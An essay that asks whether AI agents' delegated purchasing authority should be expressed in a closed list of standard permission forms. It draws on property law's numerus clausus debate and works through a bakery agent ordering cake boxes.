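# Standardized permission forms for AI agents dealing with strangers

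## What must a stranger find out before dealing with an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for someone, such as filling in forms, calling other companies' software, and placing and paying for orders. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. A third party is anyone who must decide whether to rely on the agent, such as a shop, an insurer or another agent. The agent's authority is what the principal has allowed it to do, and a third party who gets this wrong may ship goods that nobody will pay for. A permission form is a standard type of permission that means the same thing to everyone, much as a motorcycle licence means the same thing to every police officer in a country. Principals could state an agent's authority in these forms or write their own terms, and the choice affects how much work every third party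 has to do.

Suppose a bakery has a purchasing agent. The owner has told it that it may order packaging for up to $2,000 an order and $5,000 a week until 31 March. In February the agent finds a supplier with a good price on cake boxes and tries to order $1,400 worth. The supplier has never heard of the bakery, which has no account there and no record of paying its bills. Before shipping anything, the supplier has to establish:

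- that the agent is what it claims to be, and not some other program using its name;
- whom it acts for, meaning which bakery will owe the money;
- that this order is within the agent's authority;
- that the bakery has not withdrawn that authority since granting it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for agents, contains much the same list for any organization that admits a customer's agent without registration. The list includes the easily overlooked point that the organization does not know whether the agent that turns up today is the one the customer set up.

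Businesses have long had this trouble with human agents. Someone dealing with a company's representative has to consider both actual authority (what the company granted) and apparent authority (what the company's conduct led outsiders to believe it had granted). *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that the answers often depend on things an outsider cannot see, such as the company's operating agreement or a private instruction. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that older arrangements relied on people to interpret an unclear instruction, ask about it or decline to act, whereas automated systems simply operate within the rules they have. That is too strong for current language-model agents, which often stop and ask, but the supplier cannot tell whether a particular agent will, so it has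 more reason to want the limits in writing.

Agents already buy from outside businesses. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, reports that agent orders between 26 and 30 November 2026 were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Even so, agents placed only about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through ordinary store pages, where the agent fills in the boxes as a shopper would, so most of those shops probably received no separate statement of the agent's authority. Company purchasing has come closer to the bakery's arrangement. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies can now give an agent a budget on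 Amazon's marketplace for business software and decide which purchases need a person's approval. However, the buyer and vendor both already use that marketplace.

### Identity, authority and ability

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which settles what that party may do. It adds auditability, meaning that everyone involved can inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them.

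An agent may be able to do something without having permission to do it. If the bakery's agent holds the number of a company card with a $20,000 limit, it can buy an oven even if it isn't allowed to. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the same point about software tools. The tools within an agent's reach show what it can invoke, but not what it has permission to do. Bucci and Lu warn that without explicit controls this difference disappears in practice, and systems act up to the limit of what they can do. A successful payment is therefore weak evidence to the supplier that the agent had permission to buy, because it shows only that the agent had access to money.

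In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the main standards and judged authentication the most mature function, with authorization only partly covered and authority delegated through several parties not covered at all. But practice has lagged behind the available tools. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Signing has advanced since then, and Forter now advises shops to recognize agents that sign under schemes from Visa and Cloudflare.

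The principal's side has a weakness too. According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, and the rest run them on shared access keys or people's credentials. If the bakery's agent uses the owner's login, the supplier can't tell the agent from the owner, or from anyone else with the password.

Even after the supplier confirms that it is talking to the bakery's agent, it has to check the order. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, list ways in which an agent can produce a valid signature and still be in the wrong: it may be acting outside its purpose or over its total budget, its sponsor's authority may have changed, or the details may differ from the ones a person approved. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system for checking such things, but the list is valid independently of that product.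 The agent's signature would verify just as well on an order for an espresso machine, or on an order for boxes dated 2 April. A credential that establishes what an agent is also cannot guarantee what it will do next, because, as Otsuka and colleagues stress, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

South and colleagues put these requirements together under the name authenticated delegation. Delegation is the act of passing authority to an agent. It counts as authenticated, on their definition, when third parties can verify three things:

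1. the party they are dealing with is an AI agent;
2. it acts on behalf of a specific human user;
3. it has the permissions it needs for the specific actions.

The definition omits withdrawal, though their technical design provides for it. The term "human user" also doesn't fully cover the bakery's case. If the bakery is a company, someone signed on its behalf, and the supplier needs some assurance that this person had the authority to commit the company's money. Blackburn and colleagues start with an organizational record of who may act, for what purpose and within what limits.

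### What the agent brings with it

A digital signature is the basic tool. The bakery keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. To sign a permission, its software computes a string of characters from the private key and the exact text. Anyone with the public key can test whether the string was made from that text with that private key. If the agent or a thief changes "$2,000" to "$20,000", the test fails. The signature proves that someone holding the private key signed those words, but the supplier still needs a source it trusts to confirm that the key belongs to a real bakery.

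A credential is a digitally signed statement that an agent presents to show its identity or authority. A token is a compact piece of data that a program sends with a request to show that it has access. South and colleagues use three tokens, which build on existing website login systems. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and so links the user to the agent. The delegation token should also include an expiry date, or an address where a third party can check whether the user has cancelled it.

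Access tokens often list permissions as scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as "create orders", and the service that accepts the token decides what the name means. A constraint is a condition that narrows a permission. In the bakery's case, the permission is to order packaging, and the constraints are both dollar limits and the end date.

Some of these terms are easier to check than others. The supplier can check the 31 March date against a calendar and the $2,000 limit against its own invoice, once it knows whether the limit includes tax and delivery. The weekly limit is harder to check because the supplier sees only its own sales, and the agent may have spent $4,500 elsewhere on Monday. Even a service that keeps the running total can let spending exceed the limit if two orders arrive together and it checks both against the same remaining balance. Blackburn and colleagues address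 this by reserving the amount before the payment is finally cleared, so some system has to keep a total for the bakery across all its suppliers.

The word "packaging" is also unclear. It surely covers cake boxes, probably ribbon and perhaps printed labels, but a label printer is doubtful. A signature doesn't resolve this, because the bakery may have signed the form without deciding what the word covers.

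The agent may also pass part of its job to another agent, such as one that specializes in printed labels. This creates a delegation chain from the bakery to its purchasing agent to the label agent, and a supplier dealing with the label agent must be able to trace that agent's authority back to the bakery. The usual safeguard is attenuation, the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. This is easy to check for a spending limit, since $300 is less than $2,000, but whether "labels" is narrower than "packaging" depends on what "packaging" covers, which is unsettled.

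Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. Suppose the bakery dismisses the agent on 10 March. The signature on the old credential still passes its test because the text and the key have not changed, so the supplier has to look up whether the credential is still valid or accept only credentials that expire within minutes or hours. Bucci and Lu recommend checking at the time of the action. They concede that even then, the bakery may revoke authority just as an order goes through, so somebody has to decide in advance whether such an order stands. They also hold that a system must refuse if it cannot verify authority, which engineers call failing closed. This protects the bakery against orders it never allowed, but the supplier loses some sales when the lookup service is down or the supplier's software does not recognize a condition.

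### Known partners and strangers

How much of this the supplier has to do from scratch depends on its relationship with the bakery. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In some deployments, one organization runs all the agents. In others, several organizations accept shared rules, which may come from an agreement among them, such as a contract, or from the terms of a platform that connects them. In open environments, nobody vouches for anybody, there may be no contract or platform terms to rely on, and the sensible starting point is distrust.

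Suppose first that the bakery has bought from this supplier for six years under a contract. The two firms could agree once that "packaging" means the items in an attached price list, that a week starts on Monday, that limits exclude delivery, and that the bakery will send notice of any withdrawal to a particular address. This might take an afternoon and some legal fees, but the agreement would cover hundreds of orders. After that, the agent needs little more than proof that it is the bakery's agent. The terms can be unusual, because only the two firms that wrote them need to understand them.

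A stranger is a third party with no earlier dealings or contract with the principal, so it must be able to understand the agent's permissions immediately. The supplier may make only a couple of hundred dollars on a single $1,400 order, so it cannot spend an afternoon learning what one bakery means by "packaging", then do the same for a florist's agent and a hospital's, which use different wording. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets the standard that a relying party should be able to verify the agent, its principal and its authority at the moment of interaction. It also records that companies selling agent platforms increasingly issue agent identifiers under their own separate schemas. Bucci and Lu see the same danger with the permissions themselves, because organizations that read the same constraint differently will enforce it differently, and some will allow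 what the principal meant to forbid.

One response is to let principals write their own permissions and help them do so more precisely. In an open-ended scheme, issuers or services may define new permissions as needed, so the bakery can say exactly what it wants. South and colleagues consider plain English insufficient on its own because a phrase like "sensitive data" changes meaning with its context. They propose having a language model turn the owner's instructions into structured, machine-readable rules, which the owner then reviews. They acknowledge that such rules can become long and often fit only one computing environment. Even a machine-readable rule may use a category that the supplier has never seen.

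The other response is a closed vocabulary, which is a limited list of forms. Anything not on the list has no effect on third parties. The bakery might find a form for buying goods, with blanks for a limit per order, a limit per week and an end date. The supplier would learn that form once and recognize it in every credential, whether from the bakery or the florist. But the list might have no form that limits purchases to packaging. The bakery would then have to let its agent buy goods of any kind, name its suppliers in advance, or have the owner approve each order by hand. The first option gives the agent more authority than the owner intended, and the last removes much of the reason for having an agent.

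Is it easier and safer to hold every principal to a short fixed list of permissions, or to let each one write its own terms and leave strangers to work them out? Judges and lawmakers have weighed the same tradeoff in property law for much longer than software designers have, and the law lets owners create only a few recognized kinds of right.

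## Why does property law accept only a short list of rights?

Two people can put almost any promise into a contract, and a court will usually enforce it, with a few exceptions such as a promise to commit a crime. Landowners have much less freedom. They can sell land outright (a fee simple), sell it with a condition that would end the buyer's ownership, grant it for someone's lifetime (a life estate), or lease it. They can also grant some other rights, including mortgages and rights of way. In *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, the 2000 article that set off most of the modern debate, Merrill and Smith write that if an owner makes up a new kind of right, a court will generally treat it as one of the recognized kinds.

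Lawyers in continental Europe call this principle the numerus clausus, Latin for "the number is closed". English and American judges follow it too, mostly without naming it, and leave additions to the legislature. Merrill and Smith quote the comparative lawyer Bernard Rudden, who found fewer than a dozen sorts of property right in every non-feudal system he knew. They count somewhat more in American law. The list limits only the legal rights an owner can hold, so a plot of land can still have any shape, size or price.

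A contract binds the people who made it, while a property right also binds people who never agreed to it. If a landlord sells a building, the new owner has to let a tenant with a lease stay. If the old landlord had only promised a friend use of the garden, the friend might sue the old landlord but couldn't hold the new owner to the promise.

A closed list can defeat sensible agreements. American law has four types of lease: for a fixed term, from period to period (such as month to month), at will (either side can end it), and "at sufferance", which covers a tenant who stays on after a lease has ended. Suppose a landlord and tenant agree on a tenancy "for the duration of the war". A fixed term needs a calendar end date, and nobody knows when the war will end. Most courts have therefore read such agreements as periodic tenancies or tenancies at will, which lets the landlord end the lease during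 the war, even though the tenant had bargained to prevent that.

### The ironworks

The leading English case is *Keppell v. Bailey* (1834). The buyers of an ironworks had promised, for themselves and anyone who took over the works after them, to get all their limestone from one quarry and carry it on one railway. The works then passed to a new owner. The Court of Chancery held that the promise was a valid contract between the people who had made it, but that it did not bind the new owner because it was not one of the recognized burdens on land.

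Lord Brougham, who decided the case, had no objection to people binding themselves and paying damages if they broke their word, but he worried about the effect on everyone else. If owners could attach new kinds of obligation to their land, every plot might come with different ones, and it would "hardly be possible to know what rights the acquisition of any parcel conferred".

Lawyers have more often defended the closed list by arguing that unusual rights make land hard to sell. Merrill and Smith don't find this convincing. Nobody in *Keppell* suggested that the limestone promise had made the ironworks unsaleable, and the works had just changed hands. Owners can also tie up land thoroughly with recognized forms. In an American case of 1893, a man had left land to Sarah "and her heirs on her father's side", and the court refused to read this as a new kind of inheritance. He could have used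 two standard forms to leave it to Sarah for life and then to her heirs on her father's side. That would have created much the same group of possible claimants and made the land about as hard to sell.

### The watch that works on Mondays

Merrill and Smith turn Brougham's worry into an economic argument with an example about watches. A hundred people each own a watch. One of them, Anna, wants to sell Ben the right to use hers on Mondays. She can promise him this by contract. Suppose the law also let her make it a property right, so that anyone who later bought the watch would have to hand it over to Ben every Monday.

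Anna and Ben have good reason to consider how this will affect them. Ben might sell his Mondays to someone unreliable, but Anna can foresee that and charge more or refuse. She may misjudge the risk, but the law lets people make bad bargains with their own watches, and an official is unlikely to know her interests better than she does.

Later buyers of Anna's watch get it only six days a week, so they pay less for it. Anna therefore bears the loss as soon as she sells the Mondays, because her watch is worth less from then on. Anyone who buys Ben's share or lends money against the watch can likewise allow for any inconvenience in the price they offer.

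The sale also affects the other ninety-nine owners. People hear that somebody has sold the Mondays in a watch, but not who. When Emma tries to sell her watch, the buyer has to ask whether it includes Mondays. A careful buyer may also wonder about mornings, public holidays, or some restriction that nobody has thought of yet. Emma has never dealt with Anna, and this trouble doesn't lower the price that Anna gets. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people other than the person who causes it.

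Merrill and Smith use the term "measurement cost" for the effort of finding out what a right contains. It includes the cost of mistakes, since people stop checking when more checking would cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose the Monday sale is worth $10 to Anna and adds $1 to the measurement costs of each of the hundred owners. Anna gains $9 after her own $1 cost, so she goes through with it. The other ninety-nine lose $99 in total, so society is $90 poorer. They would be better off paying her $11 to drop the idea, but ninety-nine strangers would spend far more than that on finding each other and agreeing who pays what.

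The dollar figures are made up, and different ones could change the conclusion. If the extra checking cost each owner less than ten cents, the total would be under $10 and the Monday right would be worth allowing.

Many owners would use familiar forms even if the law didn't require them to. A company that issues shares wants buyers to understand them at a glance, and Merrill and Smith accept that it needs no law to make it use standard terms. But a family trying to keep a farm among cousins may care much less about whether outsiders can understand the arrangement, and a few exceptions can do a lot of damage. An American firm that sells by the kilogram mostly inconveniences itself, but one that sells by its own "pound", equal to 1.2 ordinary pounds, gives customers a reason to doubt every seller's pounds.

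### What a short list costs, and how to get more out of it

If measurement costs were all that mattered, the law should allow only one kind of property right, presumably outright ownership. That would be easy to understand, but nobody could rent a flat. Merrill and Smith use the term "frustration costs" for what people lose when the available forms don't fit their plans, as in the case of the wartime tenant.

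A good lawyer can solve that tenant's problem by writing the lease "for fifty years unless the war ends sooner". Courts recognize this as a fixed term that may end early. The solution fails only if the war lasts more than fifty years.

The two wordings are not equally clear to an outsider, although critics have taken workarounds like this as proof that the closed list is an empty formality, since people can get what they want by changing the wording. Under either wording, people may dispute whether the war ends with an armistice, with demobilization or with a peace treaty. Under the fifty-year lease, the tenant at least stays until someone settles the question. Courts have read a lease "for the duration of the war" in three different ways, so an outsider can't even be sure what kind of tenancy it is.

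The workaround also costs money. Merrill and Smith compare this cost to a pollution tax, because it discourages people from creating complicated rights unless they really want them. The burden is uneven, though, because a property company already has a lawyer who knows the fifty-year trick, while a couple who write their own lease may find out about the problem in court.

A short list of forms is much less frustrating for owners because they can combine the forms. Some of the rules are also recursive, meaning that people can apply them again to their own results. A tenant can grant a sublease, the subtenant can grant another, and so on, and someone who understands what a lease is can follow every link in that chain. An owner can also split a plot and then split the pieces, or share any of them among any number of co-owners. Merrill and Smith compare this to grammar, which lets people form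 an unlimited number of sentences from a limited vocabulary. A listener can usually understand a new sentence made of familiar words, and Merrill and Smith expect the same of a complicated arrangement made of familiar rights.

Merrill and Smith compare property to language only up to a point. People constantly coin new words, and this does little harm because speakers want others to understand them. Merrill and Smith think property is more like weights and measures in the harm that confusion causes.

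### How many forms should there be?

Each form on the list helps the people who want to use it but gives everyone else one more thing to learn and check. If *p* is the number of forms, *M(p)* the total measurement cost and *F(p)* the total frustration cost, the aim is to minimize *M(p)* + *F(p)*. Merrill and Smith also count the cost of running the system, which, like measurement cost, rises with the number of forms.

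They assume that the simplest and most widely useful forms come first. Outright ownership suits nearly everyone and is easy to grasp, so it removes a great deal of frustration at little cost. A specialized form further down the list helps fewer people, and it is harder to learn. Because people come across it less often, they also get less use out of having learned it. So as the list grows, each addition removes less frustration than the last and costs more to measure. The best length, *p\**, is the point where the two are equal:

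*M′(p\*) = −F′(p\*)*

The left side is the measurement cost that one more form would add, and the right side is the frustration cost it would remove. The example that follows uses invented figures.

| Form added | Frustration cost removed | Measurement cost added | Total net gain so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | $500 | $10 | $490 |
| 2nd | $200 | $20 | $670 |
| 3rd | $90 | $40 | $720 |
| 4th | $50 | $60 | $710 |
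| 5th | $20 | $90 | $640 |

With these numbers, the list should stop at three forms. A fourth would help some people, but everyone would have to check for it, and that burden would slightly outweigh the benefit. Allowing only one form would be a bigger mistake than allowing five.

This is an argument for optimal standardization, which may be well short of the maximum. Merrill and Smith claim only that a closed list with occasional additions is likely to be closer to the best than either a single compulsory form or complete freedom. They don't name a best number of forms or claim that the current list is the right one. Nobody in this debate has measured either curve, so a legislature can't use the model to decide whether to stop at six forms or sixteen. The model does imply that anything that makes rights easier to check, such as a public land register, should lengthen the list.

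### The rival explanation: checking who owns what

Hansmann and Kraakman (2002), in *Property, Contract, and Verification*, agree with Merrill and Smith that the problem is getting information, but disagree about which information is hard to get. They think buyers seldom have much trouble understanding a right that someone describes to them, but need a way to verify that the description is true and that nobody else holds a right the seller has failed to mention.

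Their working paper *Property, Contract, and Verifiability* (2001) had set out the argument at greater length a year earlier. Its main example is a painter who sells a picture to a collector but keeps the right to stop anyone from altering it. The collector later sells it to a second collector. The restriction is easy to understand, but the second collector needs to find out whether it exists, and can't rely on the seller, who will get a better price by keeping quiet. The painter needs some assurance that the second collector knows about the restriction. If they go to court, a judge has to work out what each of them knew.

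A contract mostly solves this problem by itself, because both sides have signed it. The painter and the second collector have never signed anything together, so the law has to provide some other kind of evidence, and there are several ways to do that:

- In France every artist has this right and cannot sign it away, so a buyer who knows the rule has nothing to check.
- In most American states before 1990, the right bound only an owner who had personally agreed to it, so a buyer who had agreed to nothing was safe.
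- A label can give the warning. The ancient Greeks put a heavy stone on mortgaged land, and leased airliners often carry a plaque. Anyone who wants the details has to look up the contract.
- A public register can record the right, and its exact terms if necessary.

These methods put the burden on different people. With a register, an artist can easily create an unusual right, but every buyer of art has to search the register, including the many whose pictures carry no such right. Someone also has to pay to run it. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that the law should support a new kind of right only if its benefit to users outweighs the burden on everybody else. They think the list is short because few kinds of right pass that test.

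They also make three direct objections to the theory of optimal standardization. One is that adding a new kind of property right, like adding a word to a language, doesn't make the existing ones harder to use. Two people trading a fee simple don't need to care that the law also recognizes the fee tail, an old form that kept land within a family line.

This is right about forms that have a name and a clear definition. It is less convincing about an open list, where a buyer can't rule out a restriction that nobody has heard of. But the watch example fits Hansmann and Kraakman's theory rather well, because Emma's buyer knows exactly what "not on Mondays" means and only wants to know whether it applies to the watch. A right that was hard to understand would have been a better example for Merrill and Smith.

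Merrill and Smith explain why the law requires standard forms for property but not for contracts. An unusual property right can burden people who had no say in it, while an unusual contract mainly burdens the few people who chose to sign it. This is a good answer to another objection, that standard contract terms work well even though people are free to depart from them.

The last and most damaging objection is that the law limits the categories of right but, within most of them, lets the parties write their own terms. Two mortgages can differ in dozens of ways. Hansmann and Kraakman say they can hardly find any type of asset for which the law offers a short menu of precisely defined rights. The law tends either to impose a single version, like the French artist's right, or to give buyers a way to check for rights and leave the content open. Hansmann and Kraakman reason that once buyers have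 to look up a right anyway, letting its terms vary adds little burden.

### How well do the two theories hold up?

*Complexity in Property* (Render, 2013) reviews a decade of argument about this last objection. Joseph Singer, one of the critics Render discusses, points out that an owner can transfer land "until Barack Obama wins the presidency", and that anyone buying into a homeowners' association must read pages of rules to learn what they may do with the house. Avihay Dorfman adds that if people can nearly always reach their goal by rearranging the standard forms, it is hard to see what the restriction simplifies.

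Render thinks this exaggerates how easily people can get around the list. She believes the list does limit how much information people have to process, and that without it property rights would become too complex for anyone to understand or enforce.

Merrill and Smith partly anticipated the point about strange conditions. Such conditions usually describe ordinary facts, like a child turning 21 or a widow remarrying, which people can understand without legal training. Today they also appear mostly in trusts, where a trustee owns the property outright and manages it for others. Someone who buys from the trustee doesn't need to know which grandchild gets the income.

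That doesn't help with the homeowners' association, whose rules bind every buyer. A buyer knows from the closed list what sort of document to look for and roughly what it can do, but still has to read it. So a standard form with room for free text saves strangers some work, but much less than a form whose text is also standard.

In *Property as Modularity*, Merrill later accepted that the simple idea of optimal standardization needed refining, because different people face different rules for the same piece of land. Passers-by need only know that they must keep out. Potential buyers and lenders face a set of formal rules. Co-owners can have almost any arrangement among themselves.

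This concedes Hansmann and Kraakman's early point that to avoid trespassing, you only need to know that the land isn't yours, however many people share it. The original article counted everyone who must respect rights in a watch among the people burdened by Monday rights, which seems too broad. The burden falls mainly on people thinking of buying, lending or renting, and on people such as repairers who must know whose instructions to follow.

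The verification theory has its own problems. Render denies that a signed contract rules out hidden claims. Suppose a company hires a software engineer who has already promised her last employer not to work for competitors. The company can't learn of that promise from her signature on the new contract. Buyers of land can also lose out through rights they had no warning of. If a man who owns a house only for his lifetime sells it as though he owned it outright, the buyer gets it only until the seller dies. Render argues that if the purpose were to keep buyers informed, the law could simply say that ownership of land doesn't pass until someone records the sale. That would inform buyers without limiting anyone's choice of rights. Her examples show that verification can't be the whole explanation, but they don't show that it is unimportant, and her own remedy for land is a better means of verification.

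### Does the rule exist at all?

The most hostile recent criticism comes from Schroeder and Carlson (2025), who deny in *Property and Information* that a numerus clausus rule exists. They found no case in which a court had refused to enforce a time share in a watch, and they found a company, Eleven James, that offered what the press called a watch time share.

The company is weak evidence. Its customers paid an annual fee and received a different luxury watch every couple of months, which sounds like a rental contract. Nothing in that description suggests that a customer held a right that would bind someone who bought the watch from the company. The lack of court cases is a bigger problem for Merrill and Smith, who had stated flatly that the law does not permit Monday rights. Hansmann and Kraakman were more careful. They think an American court might well enforce a weekend right in an heirloom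 watch against a later buyer who had clear notice of it, and that it should. The evidence of a rule is much better for land, and includes *Keppell* and the wartime leases. So the principle looks solid for land but uncertain for watches, even though a watch is the usual example for explaining the theory.

Schroeder and Carlson also doubt that unusual rights add much to a buyer's work, because a careful buyer will already check whether the seller owns the item. A watch, for example, might be stolen, or the seller might only be renting it. Asking about other rights adds one more question to that check.

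Checking for a single, well-known right like Monday use probably costs a buyer very little, perhaps less than the ten cents at which the ban stops making sense. It costs more if owners can invent rights without limit. A buyer can ask "Is this yours, and does anyone else have a claim on it?" in a few seconds. But if someone else does, and the claim is of a kind the buyer has never seen, someone has to read it and think about how a court would treat it. Neither side offers data on how often that would happen.

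Their sharpest point is about what causes the trouble for others. Merrill and Smith sometimes write as if Anna's sale caused it and sometimes as if the mere possibility of such sales did. Schroeder and Carlson observe that if the possibility is enough, Emma's buyer has to ask about Mondays even if Anna never sells hers. Anna's sale then adds nothing to the others' trouble, so it makes no sense to call that trouble an externality of her decision.

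This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic. If the cost comes from the possibility that Monday rights exist, a rule that permits them costs the hundred owners $100 in total, however many of them use it. The rule is a bad idea if only one owner uses it and gains $10, but if twenty owners each gain $10, the benefit is $200 and the law should allow Monday rights.

But the case for a closed list survives this correction, and may even be clearer for it. The comparison should be between everything that people would gain if a kind of right were available and everything that others would spend on checking for it. Individual owners can't make that comparison through their own sales, so somebody has to make it for the whole market. Only popular rights will pass the test. American law has added rights in roughly this way. Hansmann and Kraakman recount that condominiums, in which people own individual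 flats in a shared building, became part of American law only in 1961 and then spread quickly through the housing market. Several states later passed laws to recognize time shares in real estate.

Even Schroeder and Carlson concede that simplicity is better than complexity, other things being equal, and that reaching a large audience costs more than reaching a small one. They dispute how much of property law follows from these two points.

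### What the theories predict outside property

Suppose buyers could confirm instantly, and for free, who held every right in an asset, and could see the exact wording of each one. There would then be hardly any reason to keep the closed list if it exists to help with verification, but still some reason if it exists to hold down measurement costs more generally, because people would have to work out what unfamiliar wording meant.

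So the two theories lead to different expectations about other systems in which strangers rely on rights they didn't negotiate. On Merrill and Smith's account, a short list is most useful where many outsiders have to interpret the rights, each deal is too small to justify much study, and the person who writes an unusual term doesn't bear the consequences of the confusion it causes. Partners who deal with each other regularly should be free to write what they like. On Hansmann and Kraakman's account, the number of forms matters much less than a dependable way to check that a right is real and who holds it. Once that exists, people should be able to fill in the content largely as they please. If Schroeder and Carlson are right, a closed list will save little effort wherever outsiders have to make inquiries about every deal anyway.

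The supplier with the order for cake boxes has some of each problem: verifying the bakery's permission, and working out what "packaging" covers.

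## Does that argument apply to an agent's delegated authority?

Merrill and Smith argue that the closed list protects people who have to deal with rights they had no part in writing. A supplier dealing with a stranger's agent is in a similar position. However, nobody appears to have published the argument that agents' permissions should therefore come from a closed list too, and no one has tested this inference from land to agents on real transactions.

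In the nearest work, *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) also treat agents' access as a question of property. They ask who should decide whether a customer may use an agent at all. A customer with an account at an online shop may click its buttons herself, and the dispute is over whether the shop can stop her from using software to click them. Their model doesn't restrict how many kinds of permission she may give the software.

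### Where the comparison holds

Suppose 1,000 businesses send out purchasing agents, 500 suppliers deal with all of them, and every business words its own permissions. Each supplier has to interpret 1,000 wordings, which makes 500,000 interpretations in total. If the businesses all use the same five forms, the total falls to 2,500. The suppliers still have to check every order against the figures in the blanks, but a program can do that very cheaply once someone has set it up to read the form.

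The case for standard forms is stronger for agents than for land because the deals are smaller. A house buyer can afford to have a professional check the rights attached to the house, but a supplier can't afford to have one check an agent's authority for an order of cake boxes.

The person who invents a new term also avoids much of the work it causes. The bakery's owner writes the term once, but every supplier that wants the bakery's business needs software that recognizes it, checks orders against it and records the results. That software has to be ready before the first agent carrying the term arrives.

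### A supplier can refuse

A supplier that doesn't understand an agent's permission can refuse the order and then has no obligation to anyone, unlike someone bound by a property right.

Land buyers can also walk away from a deal, but they can't protect themselves by ignoring every right they don't recognize, because an old right of way may bind a new owner even if he didn't understand it. A supplier can come close to ignoring unfamiliar permissions, because the agent brings its permission with it. If the supplier's software refuses any order that depends on an unfamiliar term, that one rule covers every unusual permission, including those not yet invented.

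This removes much of the trouble in the watch example, where buyers had to ask about Monday rights merely because such rights might exist. The possibility of odd permissions costs a supplier almost nothing, because the supplier has to spend money only if it wants to accept them.

If a credential includes a permission that the supplier doesn't recognize, such as one to book a factory tour, the supplier can ignore it and judge the order on the rest. It can't safely ignore an unfamiliar constraint, because it might then sell the bakery something its owner has forbidden.

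Under such a rule, when odd wording prevents a sale, the supplier loses its profit on the boxes and the bakery pays more somewhere else. Because the bakery shares the loss, it has a good reason to choose words that suppliers already know, so common terms might spread without any rule to enforce them.

Some of the burden would still fall on outsiders. If a supplier's software rejects every third agent, the supplier may decide that agents aren't worth the trouble and require a person to call instead. That would hurt a florist whose agent carried ordinary terms.

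A refused agent may also try again without its credential. Most agent orders on Forter's network already go through ordinary store pages, where a shop sees little more than a payment card and an address. If the bakery's agent pays by card on such a page, the supplier never learns that the bakery had set any limits. Refusing unfamiliar permissions can therefore make trade less safe as well as reduce it. Nobody has published figures on how often refused agents retry without a credential.

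Permissions also usually end sooner than property rights. A right of way can outlive everyone who agreed to it, and the fee tail troubled buyers for centuries. The bakery's permission ends on 31 March. If a form turns out to be a mistake, its publishers can withdraw it, and the last credentials that use it will expire within months. A list of permission forms can therefore safely include more experiments than a list of property rights.

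Agents' permissions seem to fall between contract and property. In *The property/contract interface*, Merrill and Smith (2001) examined four such arrangements: leases, trusts, security interests (a lender's claim on particular assets) and bailments (one person looking after another's goods). They found that the law uses flexible default rules where a right affects only particular people, and fixed, standardized rules where it binds everyone. Intermediate relations get a degree of standardization "beyond pure contract but short of pure property".

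Agency wasn't one of the four, but it has the same mixture. The bakery's dealings with its agent, or with the company that runs it, concern only the parties involved, but the permission the agent shows suppliers has to make sense to anyone. If the pattern holds, the owner can give the agent instructions as unusual as they like, while the permission shown to strangers follows a standard form, though a less strict one than a right in land does.

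### When is another form worth having?

A rough test for adding a form to the list is whether

*uses × saving per use > third parties × cost of supporting the form + upkeep*

The saving is what the principal and the third party together gain compared with their next best option. For the bakery, that option might be having the owner approve an order by hand, or losing the deal. The cost of support includes mistakes as well as programming. Upkeep covers maintaining the definition, answering questions about it and correcting it.

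These invented figures illustrate the test. Suppose principals would use a "packaging only" form 400,000 times and save $5 each time, for a total of $2 million. If 200,000 third parties must each spend $50 to support the form, they spend $10 million, and the form fails even before upkeep is counted. If support costs $1 each, they spend $200,000, and the form passes as long as upkeep stays below $1.8 million. Leaving upkeep aside, the break-even cost is $10 per third party.

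Support might cost $50 if every shop has to hire someone to change its software, and $1 if a company that runs checkout software for thousands of shops changes it for all of them. The result depends heavily on how shops get their software. A form that was too expensive to add last year may be worth adding this year, even if demand for it hasn't grown.

The calculation changes again because third parties can refuse a form. Hotels and dentists have no use for a packaging form and don't have to support it. Suppose that 10,000 of the 200,000 third parties sell packaging and receive 360,000 of the 400,000 uses. If only they adopt the form, at $50 each, they spend $500,000 to save $1.8 million, so the form is easily worthwhile at a price that was too high before.

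Property law can't divide the burden as neatly, because a new right in land may concern anyone who buys land. Under this test, agents would seem to need a very short list of forms that every third party supports, plus further forms for particular trades. A principal would then need to know which suppliers accept which forms, or its agent would waste time on requests that suppliers refuse.

A form can pass the test and still fail to spread. Suppliers may not adopt it if they pay for the software while the bakery gets most of the saving. They are more likely to adopt it if it brings in sales, since one additional order worth $200 in profit would more than cover $50 of programming.

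### Agency law has no list

The bakery's owner can use any words she likes to authorize a human buyer to do anything she could lawfully delegate. Agency law has handled dealings between representatives and strangers for centuries without a closed list of permissions. Anyone who proposes such a list for AI agents has to explain why software needs one when human agents don't.

The law is flexible partly because it relies on the agent's judgment. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the rules in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law. Under these rules, actual authority extends beyond the principal's instructions to whatever is necessary or incidental to carrying them out. The agent must interpret the instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what they mean.

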